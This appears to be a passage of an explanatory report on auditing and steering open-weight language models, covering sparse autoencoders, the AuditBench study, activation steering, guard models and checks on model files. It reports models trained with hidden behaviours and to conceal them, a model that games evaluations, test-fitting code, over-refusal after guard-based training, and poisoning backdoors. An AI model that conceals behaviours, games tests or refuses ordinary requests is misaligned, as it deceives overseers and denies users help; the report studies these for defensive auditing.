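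Suppose that 50 active features leave a reconstruction error of 4, and 100 reduce it to 3. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 4.5 and 4, so training favours 100 features. If λ is 0.05, they are 6.5 and 8, and training favours 50. A higher λ gives a shorter description that leaves more out. (For the SAEs they released, McDougall and colleagues mainly used a variant that penalises the distance from a target number of active features.)

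The features come without names. To label them, McDougall and colleagues show a language model some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it to explain the difference. They then test whether a model can use the explanation to predict which other passages activate the feature. Accurate predictions make the label more believable, but the label describes only the inputs that activate the feature and gives little information about what the feature does once active.

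### Changing a part and observing the result

To find out whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, a researcher can change it and see what happens. The procedure is:

1. Choose a behaviour and a way to measure it.
2. Run the unchanged model on a set of prompts and record the results.
3. Run the same prompts again, but remove the feature or give it a different value.
4. Make a change of similar size to an unrelated feature, as a control.
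5. Compare the three sets of results, along with the model's performance on other tasks.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a simple test of this kind. A Qwen model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were during the answer and found a strong one associated with Chinese. When the team suppressed that feature and ran the model again, the Chinese disappeared and the answer otherwise stayed as intended. This is better evidence of what the feature does than its label alone, but it is a single example that the team chose as an illustration.

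Researchers can also swap in activations from a different prompt. In the spider question, they might replace the activations that seem to represent "spider" with ones from a question about ants. If the answer changes from eight to six, the model probably uses the activations in that position to determine the number of legs.

A causal test can also mislead. A large change may damage the whole model, which is why the control matters. The model may also have a second way of producing the same behaviour, so removing one component may have no effect even though the model normally relies on it.

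### The public tools

Training a full set of SAEs is expensive, and most researchers start from ones that others have published. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its widest SAEs have about a million features. It also includes transcoders, which approximate the calculation one component performs and let researchers trace how some features lead to others. Google DeepMind suggests using the suite to study jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning doesn't match its internal state. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters.

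Neuronpedia lets people explore many of these features in a browser. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions, read the passages that activate each one, and turn some of them up or down while a model writes. In October 2026 its collection included several recent models, such as Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors can also browse the features from Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* for Google's newer 31-billion-parameter model, but they can't test them on new text.

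Researchers can run their own experiments with TransformerLens, which records any internal activation and lets them edit, remove or replace it as the model runs. Version 3.0, from April 2026, supports about 9,000 models, according to TransformerLens (2026). NNsight is similar, and its users can send experiments to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that keeps large models loaded on shared servers. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that the same code can run locally or remotely, which helps people without suitable hardware.

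Speed matters a great deal for the largest models. *vLLM-Lens* reports extracting activations about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens in one test, though its developers ran the test on the computer cluster they had tuned it for. They also say a forthcoming version of NNsight nearly matches its speed on a single processor. vLLM-Lens works on models as large as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but reads only the main stream of activations that runs between layers. Lin's interp-engine, released in August 2026, reads activations at 34 kinds of location inside a model and runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

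Smaller models are not always a good substitute for larger ones. *vLLM-Lens* cites research by Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5 gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 could recognise them, but did not find the same in smaller models.

SAEs are harder to make for very large models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens at a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens per second, the recording would have taken about a year. Goodfire reached 14,000 per second on an eight-processor machine, so ten such machines could finish in six hours. Few SAEs are public for models of this size. Neuronpedia's October list has no Kimi or GLM models, and every model listed except DeepSeek-V4-Flash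 has 70 billion parameters or fewer.

Other auditing tools need no access to activations. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic published in 2025, uses one AI model to question another. It expands short instructions into long conversations and scores the results for concerning behaviour. Auditors can use it on closed models too. When they audit an open model with Petri, vLLM-Lens lets them read its activations as well.

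### An audit with known answers

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the audit failed or there was nothing to find. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by building 56 models whose hidden behaviours they knew, then measuring how often an AI agent could identify those behaviours.

The team started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained one of 14 behaviours into each copy. One model invents citations about AI safety, for example, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations or documents describing a model that behaves that way. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to, again in two ways. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing disclosure produced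 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The team ran the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with help | The model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
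| User sampling, with help | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | The model continues an answer that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

"With help" means that another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Much of the problem was that the agent didn't use the tools it had. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger one might do better.

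The three best tools all require control over the exact text that goes into the model and its format, but they don't read activations. Anyone with the weights has that control, while many closed services don't allow it. Open weights can therefore help auditors even when they don't examine activations.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate, on average, from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs were of little benefit overall, although they helped in some cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an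 SAE, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. With a different interpretability tool, which describes activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16.

The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and had the stronger training against disclosing their behaviours. Across all the tools, the agent identified these models' behaviours only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

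### False alarms

The success rates in AuditBench are a poor guide to how often the agent raises false alarms. An agent succeeds even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, an error rate that would be a problem for a real auditor reporting to a developer. Wrong leads also take up the agent's time. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. After reading Petri transcripts, it often tested for self-preservation, which it almost never considered otherwise.

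The original Llama model may have had its own odd behaviours, which the team did not remove. Some guesses that the judge marked wrong could therefore have accurately described behaviours that nobody had planted.

To estimate a false-alarm rate, auditors have to run the same procedure on unmodified models without knowing which models are unmodified. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), for example, some unmodified models gave answers that looked loyal, while conversation-based audits missed planted loyalties when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured.

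*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes an audit that fine-tunes a limited part of a model. The researchers first screened thirteen AuditBench models to check that the planted behaviours were present. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen model did. Seven models passed, and the audit worked on all seven. The result is promising, but the screening removed the models whose behaviours were faint or inconsistent, which would probably have been harder to audit.

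### When simpler methods do as well

SAEs have had mixed results in comparisons with simpler methods. AxBench, a Stanford-led comparison of ways to detect and control concepts in a model, found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In the team's earlier experiments, simple probes on raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes built from SAE features.

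This isn't surprising when the auditor already knows what to look for. A probe learns from labelled examples of that thing and can use all the activations, whereas an SAE has to represent everything at once and loses some information. For a narrow job such as detecting requests about weapons, a probe is probably the better first choice. SAEs are more useful when the auditor has no particular suspicion, as with the model that was biased against AI regulation.

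Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features are much easier to understand than the model's own neurons. EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that they are, even when the comparison kept only the most active neurons. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by studying components the model already has. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a similar objection to transcoders, concluding that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". If so, some of the expensive training mostly recovers parts the model already had.

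The disagreement arises partly because there is no accepted way to measure how good an SAE is. McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on what makes an SAE or its features good, and they list comparisons with simple baselines among the problems they hope others will work on.

### What OLMo adds

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes the weights of its OLMo models along with the training data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various points during training. Outsiders can use the extra material to answer questions they couldn't answer from the finished weights alone.

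Outsiders who have the training data can search it for test questions to find out whether the model was trained on them. They could also check a claim about filtering. If Ai2 said it had removed a certain kind of biology paper, they could look for any that the filter missed.

Checkpoints show when a model's behavior changed during training. Suppose a finished model flatters its users. A researcher can test earlier checkpoints for flattery, find roughly where it begins, and look at what the model was learning at the time. With only the final weights, the researcher could measure the flattery but would have to guess whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

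Ai2's OLMoTrace finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents they came from. If a model gives a false date, for example, a user may find the same date on a website in the training data.

A match does not prove that the model learned the date from that website. The date may appear in many places in the training data, or in different words that an exact search would miss. A stronger test would be to remove the documents, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. O'Brien and colleagues did this for a whole subject in *Deep Ignorance*, but retraining a model for each puzzling answer would be far too expensive.

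Researchers can also use the other methods in this section on Olmo 3, since Neuronpedia lists SAEs for its 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. A researcher could find a feature in the finished model and then search the training data for passages that might have produced it. However, Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading open models, and what researchers learn from it may not carry over to a model with a trillion parameters.

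### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

An auditor who finds a dangerous feature and shows that changing it changes the model's behaviour has good evidence of a problem. If the auditor searches and finds nothing, the model may be safe, but there are several other possible explanations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be unable to represent a given feature. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs introduce errors and completely miss some features that wider SAEs pick up. An SAE for one layer may also miss something that the model computes at another layer or across several.

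The feature may be in the SAE's list but inactive during the test. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 typical prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 prompts. A backdoor is even harder to find this way because its trigger may never occur in typical prompts.

An auditor may also fail to understand a feature that is active. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

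AuditBench helps estimate how much a failed search should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool did, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, as the tools did on the hardest group, the chance falls only to about 8%. Repeating the audit would help, but less than if each audit were independent, because an agent that misses something once will often miss it again for the same reason.

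Even these figures may be optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A fault that developed gradually over trillions of training tokens could be more widely spread and harder to find.

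## How can users steer an open model's behaviour?

People who run an open model can write instructions into its prompt, fine-tune it, alter its activations while it runs, or add a separate guard model. In the broadest tests so far, a well-written prompt changed a model's answers with less damage to its other abilities than editing its activations did. Fine-tuning is more useful when a change has to last, and a guard model is more useful when someone needs to check the model's inputs and outputs.

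Suppose an insurance company runs an open model to answer letters from customers. It wants formal replies and no medical advice.

| Method | Cost | Precision | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | No training, but the model processes the extra text every time | Can express detailed rules, though the model may not follow them | As long as the text stays in the prompt |
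| LoRA fine-tuning | Examples and a training run, then little or nothing | Teaches whatever the examples have in common, wanted or not | Permanent if merged into the weights |
| Activation steering | Some examples and very little computing | Adjustable strength, but with side effects | As long as the software applies it |
| Guard model | A second model to run on every message | Flags or blocks text without changing how the main model writes | As long as the operator keeps it running |

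The company would probably start with the prompt, since it can try out an instruction in minutes. But the model receives that instruction as text alongside the customer's letter, and a persistent customer may get the model to do something else.

### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so the company would have to store a complete new copy for each variant. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by leaving the original weights alone and training a pair of small matrices to go with each large one. If W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, the adapted model uses

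W = W₀ + BA

A and B are long, thin matrices that share a short side of length r, called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as r × (inputs + outputs). With a rank of 8, adapting a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs means training 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports even larger savings on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. LoRA trained 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and needed a third of the memory. The memory saving is smaller because the processors still have to hold the original model. The adapted models did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better.

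After training, the operator can permanently add BA to W₀, and the model then runs at its original speed. *DAgent* (2025) notes that the operator can instead keep the small matrices separate and load them when needed. The insurer could have one set for letters to customers and another for internal reports, and use both with the same copy of the model.

LoRA shares the weaknesses of other fine-tuning. If the insurer's sample letters are all formal and all about car accidents, the model may learn to bring up car accidents.

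### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and edits the activations instead. The simplest version, called difference in means, uses two sets of examples. The operator runs the model on some formal and some informal texts, records the activations at one layer, and averages each set. The steering direction v is the difference between the averages:

v = average for formal text − average for informal text

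While the model writes, the software changes each activation h to

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the push.

If a layer had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for formal text and (0, 1) for informal text, v would be (2, 0). If the model's activation partway through a reply were (0.5, 3), then at a strength of 0.5 the software would add (1, 0) and get (1.5, 3). The first number moves towards the formal average. The second doesn't change, because its average is the same in both sets of examples. A negative strength would push the reply towards informality.

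A real layer has thousands of numbers, and the two sets of examples will probably differ in more than formality. Suppose the formal texts were mostly legal letters, and the second number in the toy layer tracked legal vocabulary. The formal average might then be (2, 1.6), which would make v (2, 0.6). The same push would give (1.5, 3.3), and the reply would sound more formal but also more like a lawyer's. Better examples would help, but the model may represent two ideas with overlapping patterns, and then even perfect examples won't separate them.

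### Where to push, and how hard

The operator has to choose which layer to change. The early layers may not yet represent much about the text, and a change near the end leaves few layers to act on it, so people usually try several layers in the middle and measure the results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared two layers in each of two Google models. In the larger model, which has 42 layers, difference in means scored 0.32 out of 2 at layer 20 and 0.16 at layer 31. The earlier layer also scored higher in the smaller model.

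Choosing the strength is harder. In the toy layer, a strength of 0.5 left the first number at 1.5, between the two averages. A strength of 5 would raise it to 10.5, more than five times the average for formal text. The later layers have probably never processed a value that large, so their output is hard to predict. The model may produce text that is repetitive, ungrammatical or off topic.

Wu and colleagues found that, with every method whose strength they varied, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, the intended effect rose at first and then fell, so steering too strongly can lose even the behaviour the operator wanted.

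Steering can damage some of a model's abilities much more than others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering several models to judge arguments by their logic instead of by whether the conclusion sounds true. The models stayed mostly fluent at steering strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 but became much less fluent at 0.8 and above. Performance dropped sharply on factual questions, because the steering suppressed the meaning of the text, but often dropped less on formal logic.

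Those strengths don't carry over to other methods, which use different scales. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried strengths from 0.2 to 5 for difference in means and from 10 to 1,100 for another method. They also found that some weak pushes improved a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they reversed the direction, the score either didn't improve or fell. This suggests that the particular concept was affecting the model's general knowledge, because otherwise a small push in either direction should have had much the same effect.

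### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench was the first large comparison of steering with the ordinary alternatives. Wu and colleagues used two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples for each concept. For each concept, the models then had to answer ten everyday instructions while working the concept into their answers.

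Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" can't score well. An answer with full marks for the concept and fluency but only 1 for addressing the instruction gets 1.5. For each steering method and concept, the team tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions, then scored the best one on the other half.

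The table gives the average over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned by training) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

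Prompting did much better on the larger model, presumably because that model follows instructions better. Difference in means did not improve. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, came much closer to fine-tuning in performance, which suggests that a direction works better when it is trained using its effect on the model's output.

The automated judge's scores were imprecise, but they correlated with human ratings about as well as those ratings correlated with one another (0.58 and 0.57, based on five people rating 30 answers each). The task may also have suited prompting, because it is easy to ask for a mention of a bridge and much harder to put some other behaviours into words.

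The low scores for sparse autoencoders were partly due to poorly chosen features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and got close to LoRA's score on AxBench. On Gemma-2-9B, however, LoRA scored well below prompting.

### What else changes when the push works

Yang and colleagues used a test suite called SteerScope to run 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measure eleven possible side effects, including worse performance in mathematics, changes in social bias, and refusals of harmless requests.

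The strongest competitor to prompting was A-PSR, a method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). The paper treats prompting as a kind of steering and examines how prompts shift the activations. Common steering methods don't reproduce these shifts well, partly because they steer with the same strength at every token. A-PSR learns from the activations how strongly to steer at each token.

The results are for Gemma-2-9B with English instructions, averaged over 50 concepts (15 or fewer for full fine-tuning, which the table omits). Each column shows the change from the unsteered model on a scale of 0 to 2.

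| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A-PSR put more of the concept into the model's answers than the tailored prompt did, and had a better AxBench-style overall score. But across all eleven side effects, it made the model worse by an average of 12% of each measure's range. On both models, any activation steering method that produced more of the concept than the tailored prompt also caused more side effects.

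That conclusion could depend on how much weight each side effect gets, so the team tested a million random weightings. In 99.9% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both measures on the larger model. The figure fell to 92% when the team favoured weightings dominated by a few side effects. An operator who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore reasonably prefer steering.

Steering was also less dependable in other languages. On the smaller model, difference in means kept only 46% of its overall improvement when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while the tailored prompt kept all of its own. The gap was small on the larger model, where difference in means kept 88% and the prompt kept 95%.

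Steering also doesn't clearly need less data than LoRA. With 24 examples per concept, steering with difference in means improved the overall score by 0.21 on the larger model, compared with 0.09 for LoRA. On the smaller model, LoRA improved the score by 0.39, compared with 0.03 for difference in means. A tailored prompt outperformed both methods without needing any examples.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. In the experiment on logical arguments, steering raised Gemma-2-9B's English score to 98.3 on a measure that penalises biased answers, close to the 98.8 from fine-tuning. Prompting it to reason step by step gave only 69.9, though a prompt aimed directly at the bias might have done better. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that prompting worked better for complicated instructions, which a single steering direction couldn't handle. The insurer might get a formal tone from steering,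 but a rule such as "answer in under 200 words and quote the policy number" belongs in the prompt.

AxBench and SteerScope both used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and much larger open models may respond differently. But prompting's lead over steering in AxBench grew with model size, so there is little reason to expect steering to catch up just because models are larger.

### How guard models work

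Even a careful prompt won't stop every reply that contains medical advice. The insurer can catch some of the remaining ones with a guard model, which labels a text, for example as "safe" or "unsafe", so that other software can act on the label. The guard can check the customer's question, the main model's answer or both. Checking the question saves the compute needed to generate a bad answer, but it also blocks questions that the main model would have handled well.

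Most guards are separate models that read the conversation. *PGuard* (2026) calls these external guards and contrasts them with native guards, which use signals from inside the model they protect. A native guard needs access to that model's activations, so an operator can usually add one only to an open model.

Waiting to check a finished answer either delays it or lets the customer read part of it before the guard responds. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard that checks every token as the main model produces it. To avoid false alarms, it flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. It was about two points less accurate than the version that reads whole answers. In tests on 813 answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the problem about 86% of the time. Written-out reasoning was harder to check,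 and the guard caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

### Three guards compared

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are all open-weight guards, but they leave different decisions to the operator. The table's accuracy figures for ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that were harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flagged. A perfect score is 100.

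| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Written by the operator | Fixed categories, strict or loose | Specified safety criteria |
| Languages | 14 tested, but only in chat | 119 | – |
| ToxicChat | 79.9 | 68.9 strict, 82.8 loose | – |
| OpenAI moderation test | 82.9 | 68.8 strict, 81.3 loose | – |
| SafePro, an outside test | 50.5% detected | 10.9% detected | – |
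| Delay | Reasons before it answers | Streaming version available | Version 3.3 can reason or skip it |

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard differ mainly in who writes the rules. Qwen3Guard has nine categories, such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation, but none for medical advice. According to *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3Guard does not accept custom categories or explain its decisions, while gpt-oss-safeguard does both. The insurer could write its medical rule in ordinary language, give it to gpt-oss-safeguard and change the wording the next day.

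This flexibility makes the guard slower. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that the models take a lot of time and computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI has a similar model of its own, and uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what that model should examine. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the guards for subtle subjects, risks with few examples, and cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. The hardware is affordable, since the 20b version runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed.

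A guard that follows written rules can still misapply them. OpenAI gave its guards several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The 20b version got 43.6% of texts right, and the 120b version got 46.3%. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI says is a far larger model, scored 43.2%, so the task was hard.

Qwen3Guard's results depend a good deal on whether the operator uses its strict or loose mode. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a "controversial" label, which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode as safe. Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests of user requests, but the team chose the better mode for each test. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard called PolyGuard. Operators can choose the mode that suits their traffic, but they may need labelled examples to tell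 which that is.

Accuracy also varies across the 119 supported languages. On one multilingual test of requests, strict mode scored 92.1 in English and 75.3 in Indonesian. Loose mode averaged 43.9 over 30 less common languages.

*SafePro* (2026) offers a rare independent comparison of gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard at detecting unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. The gap in the table is large partly because the testers gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that matched the benchmark's own definition of unsafe, while Qwen3Guard used its standard categories. This illustrates why custom policies are useful, but even with a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard detected only about half of the unsafe instructions.

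Granite Guardian is harder to rank because neither SafePro nor Qwen Team's comparison included it. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a rival guard, lists four versions of Granite Guardian, the largest with 8 billion parameters. An insurer considering Granite Guardian would do best to test all three guards on a few hundred of its own letters.

### A guard depends on its operator

A guard model helps operators who choose to use it, and they can also log its labels, but like any outside filter it has no effect on a private copy run without it. A developer can try to get round this by using the guard to train the main model before release. Qwen Team did this with Qwen3-4B, rewarding it for answers that Qwen3Guard labelled safe. With reasoning mode off, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100%, as measured by a different guard, but the model achieved this by raising its refusal rate from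 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, 98.1% of answers were safe and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. Some other abilities declined. With reasoning mode on, the model's score on a difficult science test fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

Training like this puts the guard's judgement into the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. But users with enough access to strengthen a behaviour can also weaken safeguards, and the Qwen Team's results don't suggest that this safeguard would survive later fine-tuning any better than ordinary refusal training does.

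## How can a model copy be identified and checked?

The insurance company in the previous section might get its model from someone other than the developer. Model hubs carry compressed, fine-tuned and merged copies of popular models, and the copy that fits the company's hardware may come from an unfamiliar account. Before relying on it, the company would want to know whether the file is the one its publisher released, which model it was derived from, and whether it contains hidden behaviour.

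Cryptographic checks can establish with near certainty whether a model file is identical to the one released. Tests of whether one model was derived from another give only probable answers, and even a very accurate test makes many mistakes when run on every model on a hub. Hidden behaviour is much harder to check. Detectors caught most of the planted backdoors in some 2026 experiments, but the ones they caught were usually of a kind the researchers already had in mind.

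### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the company's hash matches the one on the developer's website, the company has an exact copy.

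The comparison is only as trustworthy as the source of the published hash. Someone who can replace a model on a hub page can often replace the hash beside it too. A cryptographic signature avoids this problem. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. The signature stays valid no matter how many sites the file passes through. NVIDIA, for example, says it signs each model in its NIM service so that customers can detect unauthorised changes before deploying it.

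A thief who has the developer's key can make a valid signature that looks the same as the developer's. A valid signature also doesn't show that the model is safe, since a developer can unknowingly sign a backdoored model. *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* (Harvey, 2025) describes an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

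A signature also doesn't cover modified copies, even when the change is legitimate. Compressing a model alters nearly every number in the file, so Alibaba's signature on a Qwen model can't be used to verify somebody else's compressed version. Whoever compressed it can sign the result and name the original model, but the insurer has to either trust that person or repeat the compression and check whether it produces the same file.

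Some model files are dangerous to open. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file, and attackers have used it to hide malicious programs, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A hash check protects the insurer only if the original publisher was trustworthy.

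If the insurer rents access from an inference host, it never sees the model file, so it can't calculate the file's hash. Hardware that reports what it has loaded might help. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such proposal from the company OPAQUE, but the proposal's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

### Provenance before behaviour

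*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that the guidance's advice on tampered models is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should use signatures to confirm that it has the file the publisher released before testing what the model does. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

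The order matters because a test result applies only to the file that was tested. Suppose the insurer tests a copy for a month, and its servers then download the model again from a page where somebody has replaced the file. The insurer is now running a model it hasn't tested. If it stored the hash with the results, it can detect the swap in minutes.

Behavioural tests are also a poor way to identify a model, because a copy that has lost its safeguards could do just as well as the original on the insurer's letters.

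The rule on unsigned models is modest, since it lets a company use them if it records the risk. A stricter rule would exclude many copies. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) says that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or how people have modified it.

The guidance also sorts the risks of open models into five categories and 30 narrower types. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies and their partners followed up in December with Model Risk Bench, a public set of evaluations and post-training tools with shared definitions of risk. Those evaluations are useful once a company knows which file it has.

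### Marks placed in the weights

A developer that wants to recognise modified copies needs something that survives modification. A watermark is a faint pattern that the developer puts into the weights before release. In a simple version, the developer chooses n weights and a secret list of signs, +1 or −1, one for each weight. It then moves every chosen weight by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its sign. To check a copy, it multiplies each of those weights by its sign and adds up the results:

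S = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

In an unmarked model, the signs are unrelated to the weights, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The sum is typically about σ√n in size, where n is the number of weights and σ is their typical size. A mark of size ε on each weight adds nε. With a million weights of typical size 0.02 and a mark of 0.0002 on each, the unmarked sum is typically about 20 and the mark adds 200.

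The table applies the same arithmetic to copies that somebody has changed.

| Change to the model | Left by the mark | Typical size by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning that shifts each weight randomly by about 0.002 | 200 | 20.1 | 9.95 |
| Compression that rounds weights to steps of 0.008 | 200 | 20.1 | 9.93 |
| Equal merge with an unmarked close relative | 100 | 20 | 5 |
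| Distillation into a new model | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Rounding the weights does little harm to the mark, even though each rounding step is 40 times the mark's size. The mark pushes about one weight in 40 to the next step, and the average shift survives across a million weights. Merging halves the mark, but an unmarked model would reach the remaining ratio of 5 only about once in 3.5 million tries. Distillation removes the mark because the new model learns from the old one's outputs, not its weights.

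These figures come from an idealised calculation. In practice, fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, and someone trying to remove the mark would make larger changes than someone only adapting the model.

A hub that hosts open weights can check for the mark only if it knows the secret signs, but publishing them would show everyone where the mark is. If the developer keeps them secret and checks for the mark itself, outsiders have to trust the result it reports. The developer also can't add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

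### Testing for shared ancestry

Ancestry tests look for unintended similarities between models. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they have the same design and data. But a fine-tuned copy keeps most of its parent's weights.

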